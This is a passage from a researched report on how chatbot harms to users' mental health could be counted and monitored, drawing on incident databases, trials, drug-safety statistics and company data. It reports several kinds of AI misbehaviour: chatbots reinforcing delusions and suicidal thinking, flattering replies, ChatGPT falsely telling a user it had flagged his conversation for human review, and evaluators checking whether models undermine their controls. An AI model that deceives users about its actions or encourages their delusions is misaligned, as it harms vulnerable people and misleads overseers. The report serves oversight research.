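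The outcome was fatal in 19 of the 21 articles about children, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. Newspapers report a teenager's death much more readily than a month of distress, so the difference doesn't mean that a child in crisis is more likely to die than an adult. All 71 articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, when several families sued OpenAI, and most of the articles mentioned a lawsuit. Only four acknowledged another possible explanation for what had happened.

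Incident databases collect such stories on a larger scale. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports of harm from AI. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

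The number of entries rose almost tenfold in a year, but many repeated the same event or discussed chatbots' behaviour in general. After removing these, the researchers had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. These numbers are far too small to establish a trend. They don't show that harm was rare either, because the database misses deaths that journalists don't hear about.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what they are exposed to, which event to count and over what period. For example, "How many AI suicides were there?" would become something like "Among US teenagers who used a companion chatbot in 2025, how many attempted suicide?" The revised question is much harder to answer, but an analyst would know what to count and how many people to divide by.

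### Why the counts cannot be combined

The six counts measure different things in different groups of people.

| Source | What it counts | Where the data come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of a problem | Everyone using ChatGPT in a given week | 0.07% for psychosis or mania; 0.15% each for suicidal planning and emotional attachment |
| Moore and colleagues | Messages | 19 people whose logs showed delusions | 391,562 messages, with delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages |
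| Morrin and colleagues | Accounts of harm | People who wrote to a support group | 185 accounts, 102 describing delusions |
| Aarhus University | Patients with possible harm | Psychiatric records from one Danish region over almost three years | 38 of about 54,000 patients |
| Chung and colleagues | News articles | Google searches in English and French | 71 articles about 36 cases |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Entries in the OECD monitor | News reports of incidents in the United States | 8 in 2024 and 77 in 2025 |

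The Danish researchers found possible harm in 38 of 53,974 patients. That is 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania only by coincidence. OpenAI estimated how many members of the general public showed signs of severe illness in one week, whatever the cause. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes linked a chatbot to any of several problems over almost three years.

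Adding the counts would also count some people more than once. The Human Line Project supplied both the 185 accounts and some of the chat logs, so the same person could appear in both. Some people who shared logs had told their stories to journalists, so they could also be in the news articles and the incident databases.

Incident databases can even record studies as incidents. The OECD's monitor has an entry for the Danish research, titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", although Aarhus University had stressed that the study did not document a direct causal relationship. Similarly, the AI Incident Database, another collection of news reports, included an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs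 of suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues used an AI model to read the database. It estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm in 2025, compared with two in 2024, and almost all of the 2025 estimate came from that statement and one other general report.

### What a test of replies measures

Tests of chatbots produce tidier numbers, which people can easily mistake for counts of harm. One such test, OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, contains 1,215 artificial conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 criteria for judging replies, some weighted more heavily than others, according to *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a brief from the Chinese technology news site DoNews. OpenAI says that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, whereas this one also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else.

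A higher score means that a model's replies met more of the criteria that clinicians considered important. That standard is partly a matter of opinion, since in OpenAI's earlier work on mental health, clinicians judging whether a reply was desirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Because the conversations are artificial, the score also can't measure whether users feel better or worse afterwards.

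Simulated users allow fair comparisons between models, which real conversations rarely permit. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is good evidence that newer models handle such conversations better. But Transluce designed many of the simulated users to be difficult, so a rate of 10% would not mean that the model reinforces the delusions of one in ten real users who have them.

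Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many real conversations involving suicidal planning got bad replies from chatbots. They took OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and applied it to all chatbot users in the United States, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often chatbots had replied badly. By their estimate, the share of these conversations with bad replies fell from about 60% to a third, but the number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million because many more people were using chatbots.

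A company could therefore report steadily better test scores while more of its users received bad replies. The totals are probably much too high, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations for its tests. It warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. Even accurate rates would only give a count of conversations rather than harmed users. Some users ignore a bad reply, and others may get worse over months of replies that would each have passed the test.

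## How could a monitor tell harm from coincidence?

Suppose 100 million Americans use a chatbot every week. Roughly 14 in every 100,000 people in the United States die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 14,000 of the chatbot's users would die by suicide in a year, or about 270 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Most would have used it within days of their deaths because they used it every week.

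Those 14,000 deaths reflect the background rate, which is how often an event would occur among the same people without the product. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicide plan is reason enough to fix the chatbot. But to learn whether chatbots are raising the number of deaths, a monitor has to compare the rate of deaths among users with the background rate.

### Why users and non-users are hard to compare

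People often get worse for reasons unrelated to a product. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 6% to 8% of each group had got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety. If the researchers had followed only the people who asked for advice, they might have reported that one in 14 deteriorated after consulting a chatbot, and missed that people who discussed hobbies deteriorated at much the same rate.

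Comparing users with non-users would introduce confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in some other way that affects the outcome. Suppose people with depression are ten times as likely to die by suicide as people without it, and make up 20% of a companion chatbot's users but 10% of non-users. Users would then die by suicide about 47% more often than non-users, even if the chatbot had no effect on suicide risk.

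Reverse causation is also likely, because feeling worse can lead someone to use a chatbot more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more for company. People who used chatbots more later reported more loneliness on a single question, but they did not report less connection on a broader measure. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the effect of chatbot use on loneliness was the more surprising finding, but it is also less certain, because the analysis was exploratory and the two measures gave different results.

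The same doubt applies to a Stanford study described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). People with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being, but they may have turned to the companions because they were already unhappy.

Even a randomised study can leave it unclear whether a chatbot caused harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak, and to discuss particular kinds of topic. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the five-minute minimum, so the link the study found between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation. The researchers adjusted for participants'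 initial loneliness, but a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more likely to have long conversations with the chatbot.

### What reports of harm can show

Drug regulators usually don't know how many harmful events go unreported. They therefore look for disproportionality, meaning that one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Here is an invented example:

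| | Reports of suicidal thoughts | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

The ratio is (30/970) ÷ (1,000/99,000), or about 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.4. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a regulator would probably investigate.

But drug X could have a ratio of 3.1 without tripling the risk of suicidal thoughts. Doctors may prescribe it to people who are already depressed, or a newspaper story may have prompted doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. The drug may also cause fewer headaches and rashes than other drugs, so suicidal thoughts would make up a larger share of its reports.

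Chatbots are an extreme case of this last problem because they don't cause rashes. If a chatbot had 100 reports and 75 concerned suicidal thoughts, its ratio against the other drugs in the table would be almost 300. That number would mostly reflect which problems people think to report about a chatbot. Comparing chatbots with each other would make more sense, though a companion app and a coding assistant would still attract different complaints.

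A monitor cannot estimate risk from reports of harm without knowing how many people use the product. Three hundred reports of suicidal crises in a year would be alarming for an app with 10,000 users, but for an app with 100 million, that is far fewer crises than one would expect even if the app had no effect. Chatbot companies could supply a rough user count, but nobody would know what share of crises were reported.

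### Varenicline: a warning that lasted seven years

The FDA approved varenicline, sold in the US as Chantix, in 2006 to help people stop smoking. After many reports of psychiatric problems among people taking it, the agency added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, in 2009, according to The Hospitalist. The reports were hard to interpret because many people taking varenicline would have had such problems without it. Smokers have more mental illness than other people, and giving up nicotine can make anyone anxious or low.

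In 2014 Pfizer asked the FDA to remove the boxed warning from its quit-smoking drug Chantix, citing observational studies and combined results from earlier trials. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label* recounts that the agency's advisers voted to wait for a large randomised trial. The FDA had required Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of bupropion, another quit-smoking drug, to run one.

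That trial, EAGLES, recruited 8,144 smokers at 140 centres in 16 countries, according to The Carlat Report. The researchers divided them into people with and without psychiatric disorders, then randomly assigned each group to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Neither varenicline nor bupropion significantly increased serious psychiatric events compared with the patch or placebo. Such events affected about 2% of people with no history of mental illness and 5% to 7% of those with one. Psychiatric history therefore predicted these events much better than treatment did.

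Even then, the FDA's 19 voting advisers disagreed. Ten wanted to remove the warning, four to modify it and five to keep it, The Hospitalist reported. The FDA removed it in December 2016, according to Pfizer's *FDA Approves Removal Of Boxed Warning Regarding Serious Neuropsychiatric Events From CHANTIX* (2016). UW-CTRI's *FDA Removes Boxed Warnings from 2 Quit-Smoking Medications* (2017) explains that some risk remained, especially for people with a mental illness, but that it was lower than the FDA had suspected.

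The FDA had good reason to warn people in 2009, when it had alarming reports and no large trial. But during the seven years of the warning, some smokers may have gone without a drug that would have helped them quit. A mistaken warning about chatbots could similarly discourage someone with no other support from using one.

### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

The FDA recently completed a similar inquiry into GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The versions approved for weight loss, including Wegovy, carried a warning about suicidal thoughts from the start because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* cites a 2023 Reuters search of the FDA's database that found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour since 2010 among people taking these or similar drugs. Millions of people take them,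 so 265 reports could reflect either a serious risk that people rarely report or no added risk.

In July 2023 the FDA began to investigate further. Individual trials had recorded too few cases to be conclusive, so it combined data from 91 placebo-controlled trials, covering 107,910 patients. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in depression, anxiety or psychosis.

The agency also ran a cohort study, which follows groups of people over time and compares their outcomes. It used insurance claims to compare self-harm among 1,161,983 people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug and 1,081,155 who had started a different type of diabetes drug. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, it found no added risk. On January 13, 2026, the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning from Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound.

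The trials and the cohort study had different weaknesses, so their agreement is reassuring. The trials used random assignment but recorded few cases of suicidal behaviour. The cohort was much larger, but everyone in it had diabetes, so its results apply less directly to people who take the drugs only to lose weight. Trials can also confirm that a fear is justified, as they did for antidepressants and suicidal thoughts in children.

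The FDA compared people starting one diabetes drug with people starting another because the two groups were likely to resemble each other more than they resembled people taking nothing. A chatbot monitor could likewise compare new users of one companion app with new users of another. If it could also obtain their medical records, it might find that one app was more dangerous than the other, but it could not tell whether both were harmful.

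A larger cohort would not remove confounding, so even a company with 800 million users could get a precise but wrong estimate of harm. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) simulated an exposure that had no effect, along with a weak confounder. As they added more people, the estimate became more precise but converged on the wrong value.

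Researchers can check for such bias with negative controls, which are outcomes that the product almost certainly doesn't cause. Schuemie and colleagues chose 93 for a swine flu vaccine, including bruised toes. If vaccinated people seem to have more bruised toes, something is wrong with the comparison. Comparisons with the previous year's rates often failed this check, but comparing each person's weeks after vaccination with their other weeks worked much better.

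Likewise, if heavy chatbot users had more bruised toes than other people, that would suggest the groups differ in ways that chatbots didn't cause. Comparing a person's weeks of heavy and light use would be less reliable than the equivalent comparison for vaccines, because a crisis may lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night, whereas few people get a flu vaccine because they are about to have a seizure.

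### Checking every week for a rise

US health agencies check medical records for side effects of new vaccines as often as weekly. They commonly use the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Like a trial's stopping boundaries, it allows for repeated looks at the data. At each look, the analyst calculates:

O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

Here O is the number of events observed so far and E is the number expected from the background rate. If O is no larger than E, the analyst records zero. A higher value means the background rate explains the events less well. To set the threshold, analysts can simulate many surveillance periods in which the vaccine has no effect and choose a value that only 5% of them ever cross.

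Suppose the background rate predicts ten seizures by a certain date and the threshold is 3.5. With 15 seizures, the formula gives 1.1 and surveillance continues, while with 20 it gives 3.9, which is a signal. An older version of the test required researchers to guess in advance how much a vaccine might raise the risk. MaxSPRT estimates the increase from the data instead.

*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer researchers, describes two early successes of this kind of surveillance. In 2005, reports of a rare nerve disorder, Guillain–Barré syndrome, increased after a new meningitis vaccine came into use, but weekly monitoring found no link. Monitoring also detected extra seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and doctors went back to giving the chickenpox vaccine separately.

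All 18 studies in the review concerned vaccines. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that vaccines suit the method because exposure is brief and side effects usually appear soon afterwards. The method can also work for other products. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes an earlier test on five drugs with known risks. MaxSPRT detected four of the risks and gave no false alarms for two drugs used as negative controls.

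People use chatbots for months, and the harm may build slowly, so a monitor could not rely on counting events in the weeks after someone's first conversation. But a model update has a date, as a vaccination campaign does, so a monitor could compare the number of users with signs of psychosis after an update with the number expected from the months before.

The monitor would have to count harm the same way before and after a new chatbot model is introduced. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes early tests of vaccine monitoring in which recorded seizures rose over the years, probably because data collection improved. As a result, seizures seemed less common after an old whooping cough vaccine than after its gentler replacement. A more sensitive classifier could make a new chatbot model look dangerous in the same way. Running the new classifier on old conversations would help, but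 it would change the earlier counts, and according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, most tests of this kind assume those stay fixed.

### What randomised studies of chatbots have found

Random assignment addresses background rates, confounding and reverse causation at once. If researchers assign chatbots at random, the groups should have similar numbers of depressed people and of crises that would have happened anyway. Several teams have run such studies since 2025, most lasting from a few days to four weeks. Average effects on well-being have been small or undetectable.

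Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, though a study of that size could easily miss a small one. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more effect on their social lives, but that perception was not randomly assigned.

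In another experiment, 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a fellow student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those texting another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot improved students' mood after conversations but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. The researchers stress that they found no evidence of harm. Other experiments are more favourable to chatbots. Those in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that AI companions relieved loneliness.

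Larger studies have compared different kinds of chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal workings to make it friendlier or more distant. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Those with the friendlier versions were about six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. But their emotional health was no different on average, with a confidence interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so a substantial average effect over those four weeks is unlikely.

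A monitor that tracks only average well-being can miss people who do badly. It would have missed a pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependence, in which participants became sadder about conversations ending while enjoying them less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a friendlier chatbot instead of a more distant one, one extra person would develop this pattern. The statistical evidence for the difference was modest, and the pattern isn't a diagnosis.

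In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and people with the flattering chatbot spent no less time with other people. But the difference resulted from a design choice that companies make for all their users at once.

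Many studies have no group that goes without a chatbot, which makes it harder to learn how chatbots affect people. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from chatbots on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots used personal information and others did not. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But everyone used a chatbot, so the study could not show how they would have fared without one.

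None of these studies could have detected a rare catastrophe. At the US suicide rate, one would expect about 0.02 suicides among 2,028 people in four weeks, or one suicide in every 46 studies of that size. Researchers also have to protect participants, so Luettgau and colleagues, for instance, filtered out harmful advice before anyone saw it. The results are fairly reassuring about brief, supervised use by ordinary adults, but they provide little evidence about someone in a manic episode who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day.

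### Using a staged rollout as an experiment

AI companies can run much larger experiments than universities can. In a staged rollout, a company gives a new model to some users first and leaves the rest on the old one. If it chooses those users at random, the rest form the comparison group that chatbot monitors otherwise lack.

Suppose that a classifier flags 0.07% of users each week for possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, and that a new model raises this by a tenth, to 0.077%. With 1 million users in each group, the company would expect to flag 700 on the old model and 770 on the new one. The same rough calculation as for the tamoxifen trial gives:

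z = (770 − 700) / √(770 + 700) ≈ 1.8

That is just below the usual threshold of 1.96. The company could honestly report no significant difference and release the model to everyone. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 56,000 more people flagged every week.

With 5 million users in each group, the expected counts are 3,500 and 3,850, and z is about 4.1, a difference that would be very hard to attribute to chance. The company would need about 2.4 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Any of the largest chatbot companies could reach those numbers in a week.

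These figures apply if the company counts each user once, makes a single comparison and keeps counting people who stop using the chatbot. If it dropped those people, a model that drove its most distressed users away would look safer. Testing 1 million users for five weeks is not the same as testing 5 million for one, because many of the same people would be flagged again. A company that checked 20 kinds of harm every week would also need stricter thresholds, or false alarms would be common.

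Most importantly, the rollout compares a new model with an old one. If both make users equally dependent, the difference will be zero.

### Why a flagged conversation is only a stand-in for harm

Flagged conversations can increase without any increase in illness. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt slightly more comfortable disclosing personal information to friendlier chatbots. If a new model is easier to confide in, more users may mention suicidal thoughts they already had. The classifier would then flag more users, although telling the chatbot might have helped some of them. A curt model could reduce flags by discouraging people from saying how they feel.

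Classifier errors can also hide a real increase. If half of the 0.07% are false alarms, and the new model doesn't change how often they occur, a 10% rise in real cases becomes a 5% rise in flags. In the test with 5 million users per group, z would fall from 4.1 to about 2.1. To learn whether more flags mean more harm, someone would have to read a sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which model produced them, and then find out what happened to the users.

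Deaths are a much clearer outcome than flags, but they are so rare that even a rollout to millions would struggle to detect a modest increase. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of deaths needed is:

D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln RR)²

RR is the death rate on the new model divided by the rate on the old one. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. If the death rate is 10% higher on the new model, RR is 1.1 and D is about 3,450 deaths across the two groups.

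At 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, each group would need about 610 million person-weeks to reach that number. With 5 million users per group, the test would last more than two years, by which time the company would probably have replaced both models. With 50 million per group, it would take 12 weeks. The calculation also assumes that the model's effect begins at once and stays constant, and that the monitor learns of every death and can match it to the right account. At present, when a user dies, the company may know only that they have stopped logging in.

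A doubling of suicides would be much easier to detect. Detection would require about 65 deaths in all, or roughly 8 million person-weeks per group, which groups of 5 million would reach in less than two weeks. A monitor with access to death records could therefore detect a doubling quickly, but it would probably miss a 10% rise, which would mean 1,400 more deaths a year among the 100 million Americans in the earlier example.

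Surveys could detect harms that are more common than suicide, and could measure them more directly than flagged conversations do. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, roughly 7% of people got noticeably worse within a few weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 7.7%, a monitor would need about 22,000 people in each group to answer the same short questionnaire before and after a rollout. A large company could survey that many people, but the users who had become most unwell might be the least likely to reply.

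## What data would a monitor need, and how could it see them without exposing users?

An AI company can compare two models on millions of users, survey those users a month later and keep the results private. An outside monitor would need those results and some of the conversations behind them, which may include things users have never told a friend or a doctor. But it could do much of its work with totals, and would have to read far fewer conversations than one might expect.

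### What to ask for

| Data | What a monitor could learn | Who holds them now |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rates by model version and age group | Whether signs of distress rise after an update, and among whom | The company |
| Results of product experiments | Whether a feature made users better or worse off, including features the company dropped | The company |
| Samples of flagged conversations | How often the flags are right, and what the chatbot replied | The company |
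| Users' complaints | Harms that nobody built a classifier to find | The company, and some support groups |
| Logs of model changes | Which version a person was using when trouble began | The company |
| Health outcomes | Whether flagged users later became ill or died | Hospitals, insurers and death registries |

OpenAI appears to hold most of this data, except the health outcomes. It says it uses classifiers to check text, images and audio in real time. According to its alignment blog, it has also used AI judges to review millions of conversations and record how the model's mistakes seemed to affect users. It also compares model versions, and reported a 39% improvement in safe replies about suicide and self-harm in tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

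The monitor needs separate rates for each age group because an overall rate can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a tenth of users are under 18, and teenagers and adults start with the same flag rate. If a new model doubles the rate among teenagers and leaves the adult rate unchanged, the overall rate rises by only a tenth.

Logs of model changes would help show whether someone had used a faulty version, such as the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI soon withdrew that update, which it said had also led ChatGPT to fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company said it had not caught the problem before launch.

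Health outcomes are the hardest data to get. In education, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) examines how AI affects a learner's progress over time as well as their final exam results. But a school can share marks much more easily than a hospital can share diagnoses, and few people would want a chatbot company looking up their medical records.

A neutral agency, such as a national statistics office, could match chatbot accounts to hospital records. The company would send it account details and flags but no conversations, and the health service would send dates of hospital admissions. After matching them, the agency would delete the names and give the monitor a table of totals. This would require users' consent or a law allowing it, and would miss people who had signed up under a false name.

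### Allan Brooks and the chats nobody read in time

For almost a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate depended on him. Brooks later let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analyse the transcripts, which contain more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reported that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

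Software OpenAI already had could have picked out this conversation. Those flags don't prove that the company ignored a warning, because Adler applied the tools afterwards, and *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on conversations at the time. Brooks's experience was in May, after OpenAI had begun withdrawing the flattering update, so a monitor with the change log would have had reason to doubt that the rollback had solved the problem.

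When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it was escalating the matter and had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks was sceptical and wrote to the company's support team himself, but someone who believed the chatbot would have had no reason to complain again. Complaint totals would then be too low because they would omit people the chatbot had misled.

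Brooks told the support team about a "severe psychological impact" and offered to send the transcripts. He received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. When he objected, he received general advice about chatbots' errors. A third attempt, with files of excerpts attached, was no more successful. Adler sympathises with the support staff, who receive a huge number of messages and often lack the training to help someone in crisis. But a monitor that regularly read a random sample of complaints might have found a detailed account of a harm few people were then looking for.

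OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Khaleej Times, also carried by MIT Media Lab). The story also reports that a study of heavy users in early 2025 gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues considered the study too small and loosely designed, and the company set the idea aside until months later, after reports of severe harm. The doubts may have been reasonable, but a monitor that knew about the study could have asked for a larger, more carefully designed one.

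Human review also has limits. In 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others, and could ban those users' accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. One woman, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

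If reviewers can't keep up, the number of dangerous conversations they confirm depends partly on how many reviewers there are. Hiring ten more could double the count even if users' conversations hadn't changed. A monitor would need to know how many conversations the team has confirmed as dangerous, how many flagged ones are still waiting for review, and how long they have been waiting.

### What outsiders can test without access

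Outsiders can still learn a good deal by posing as users. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, its researchers repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk".

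Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play. But ChatGPT failed to refer the supposed teenager to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. If real teenagers' accounts behave the same way, OpenAI's figures for adults will include some children.

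OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). That could be partly true of the alerts, because a system that uses someone's history might treat a new account differently from a real teenager's. But a real teenager can open a new account during a crisis, and parents would reasonably expect an alert then.

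The testers can't see how quickly OpenAI alerts real parents or how many conversations about suicide lead to no alert, so OpenAI could help settle the dispute by sharing those figures. The testers also can't be sure that the teen features caused every difference between their two rounds of tests, because OpenAI might have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. They have a conflict of interest too, since the institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it rates, though it says it alone controls its findings.

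### Ways of sharing the data

Regular reports of totals would expose users least. They should include the number of users in each group, the classifier's error rates and the dates of any changes to the classifier. Even totals can identify people if the groups are small. If a table showed one flagged 14-year-old in a small town, neighbours might work out who it was, so statistical agencies commonly hide very small counts.

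Totals alone can't show whether the flags are right, so somebody outside the company has to read some conversations, though not many. If OpenAI flags 560,000 people in a week for possible psychosis or mania, the monitor could estimate the share of false alarms to within about five percentage points by reading the conversations of a random sample of 400, fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged.

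Cases that the classifier misses are much harder to find. If one in 10,000 unflagged users is a missed case, a random sample of 400 unflagged users has about a 4% chance of including one. The monitor would do better to read conversations that the classifier almost flagged, and to test the classifier on conversations from people known to have come to harm.

Monitors could read these samples in a secure room, on computers that block copying. Auditors can also work in a secure enclave, a protected computer system where they can analyse confidential data but take away only approved results. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an enclave from the AI auditing organisation AVERI, which Carly Tryens presents as a middle way between sharing everything and sharing nothing. Neither arrangement makes a conversation anonymous. A user who mentions a rare job, a divorce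 and a child's illness may be recognisable without a name, so the monitor would also need a record of who read what, and penalties for trying to identify anyone.

A monitor could read summaries instead of whole conversations. OpenAI already produces "safety summaries" to give ChatGPT context in sensitive conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. That is good enough for sorting cases, but the monitor would want to compare some summaries with the original conversations, because a model that mistakes flattery for support might also describe a flattering reply as supportive.

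Software can also analyse conversations without anyone reading them. OpenAI has previewed a system called Private Safety Processing for customers with strict privacy requirements. It analyses their content without giving OpenAI's staff access, then discards the data and keeps only narrow signals of abuse. OpenAI built it to catch abusive customers, but a similar system could count users in distress. However, once the system has deleted the text, nobody can check whether it flagged a conversation correctly.

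Users can also donate their transcripts, as Brooks did. They can explain what happened next and, if they wish, share their medical records. But people who believe a chatbot has hurt them are more likely to volunteer, and their conversations may reveal secrets about relatives who never agreed to take part. A monitor could get a fairer picture by inviting a random sample of users to donate, though many would probably refuse. This sample would supply the ordinary conversations missing from Moore and colleagues' study of delusional users.

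Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, even if the company would rather not share it. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, but it does not choose the researchers.

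Researchers' access to chatbot data depends largely on which services the European Commission formally designates as very large. If it designated only a chatbot's search function, researchers might not be able to obtain private conversations about suicide. The process for requesting data also suits a single research project better than a monitor that needs new figures every month.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

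In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work with some of its internal systems. OpenAI calls this "embedded assessments". In September, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

The assessors are studying whether models behave as their developers intend:

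- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire is examining the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
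- Transluce is spending six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

None of these plans mentions psychological harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says staff will read transcripts from training and tests, and does not mention users' conversations. There is no obvious reason later assessments could not include those conversations. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm.

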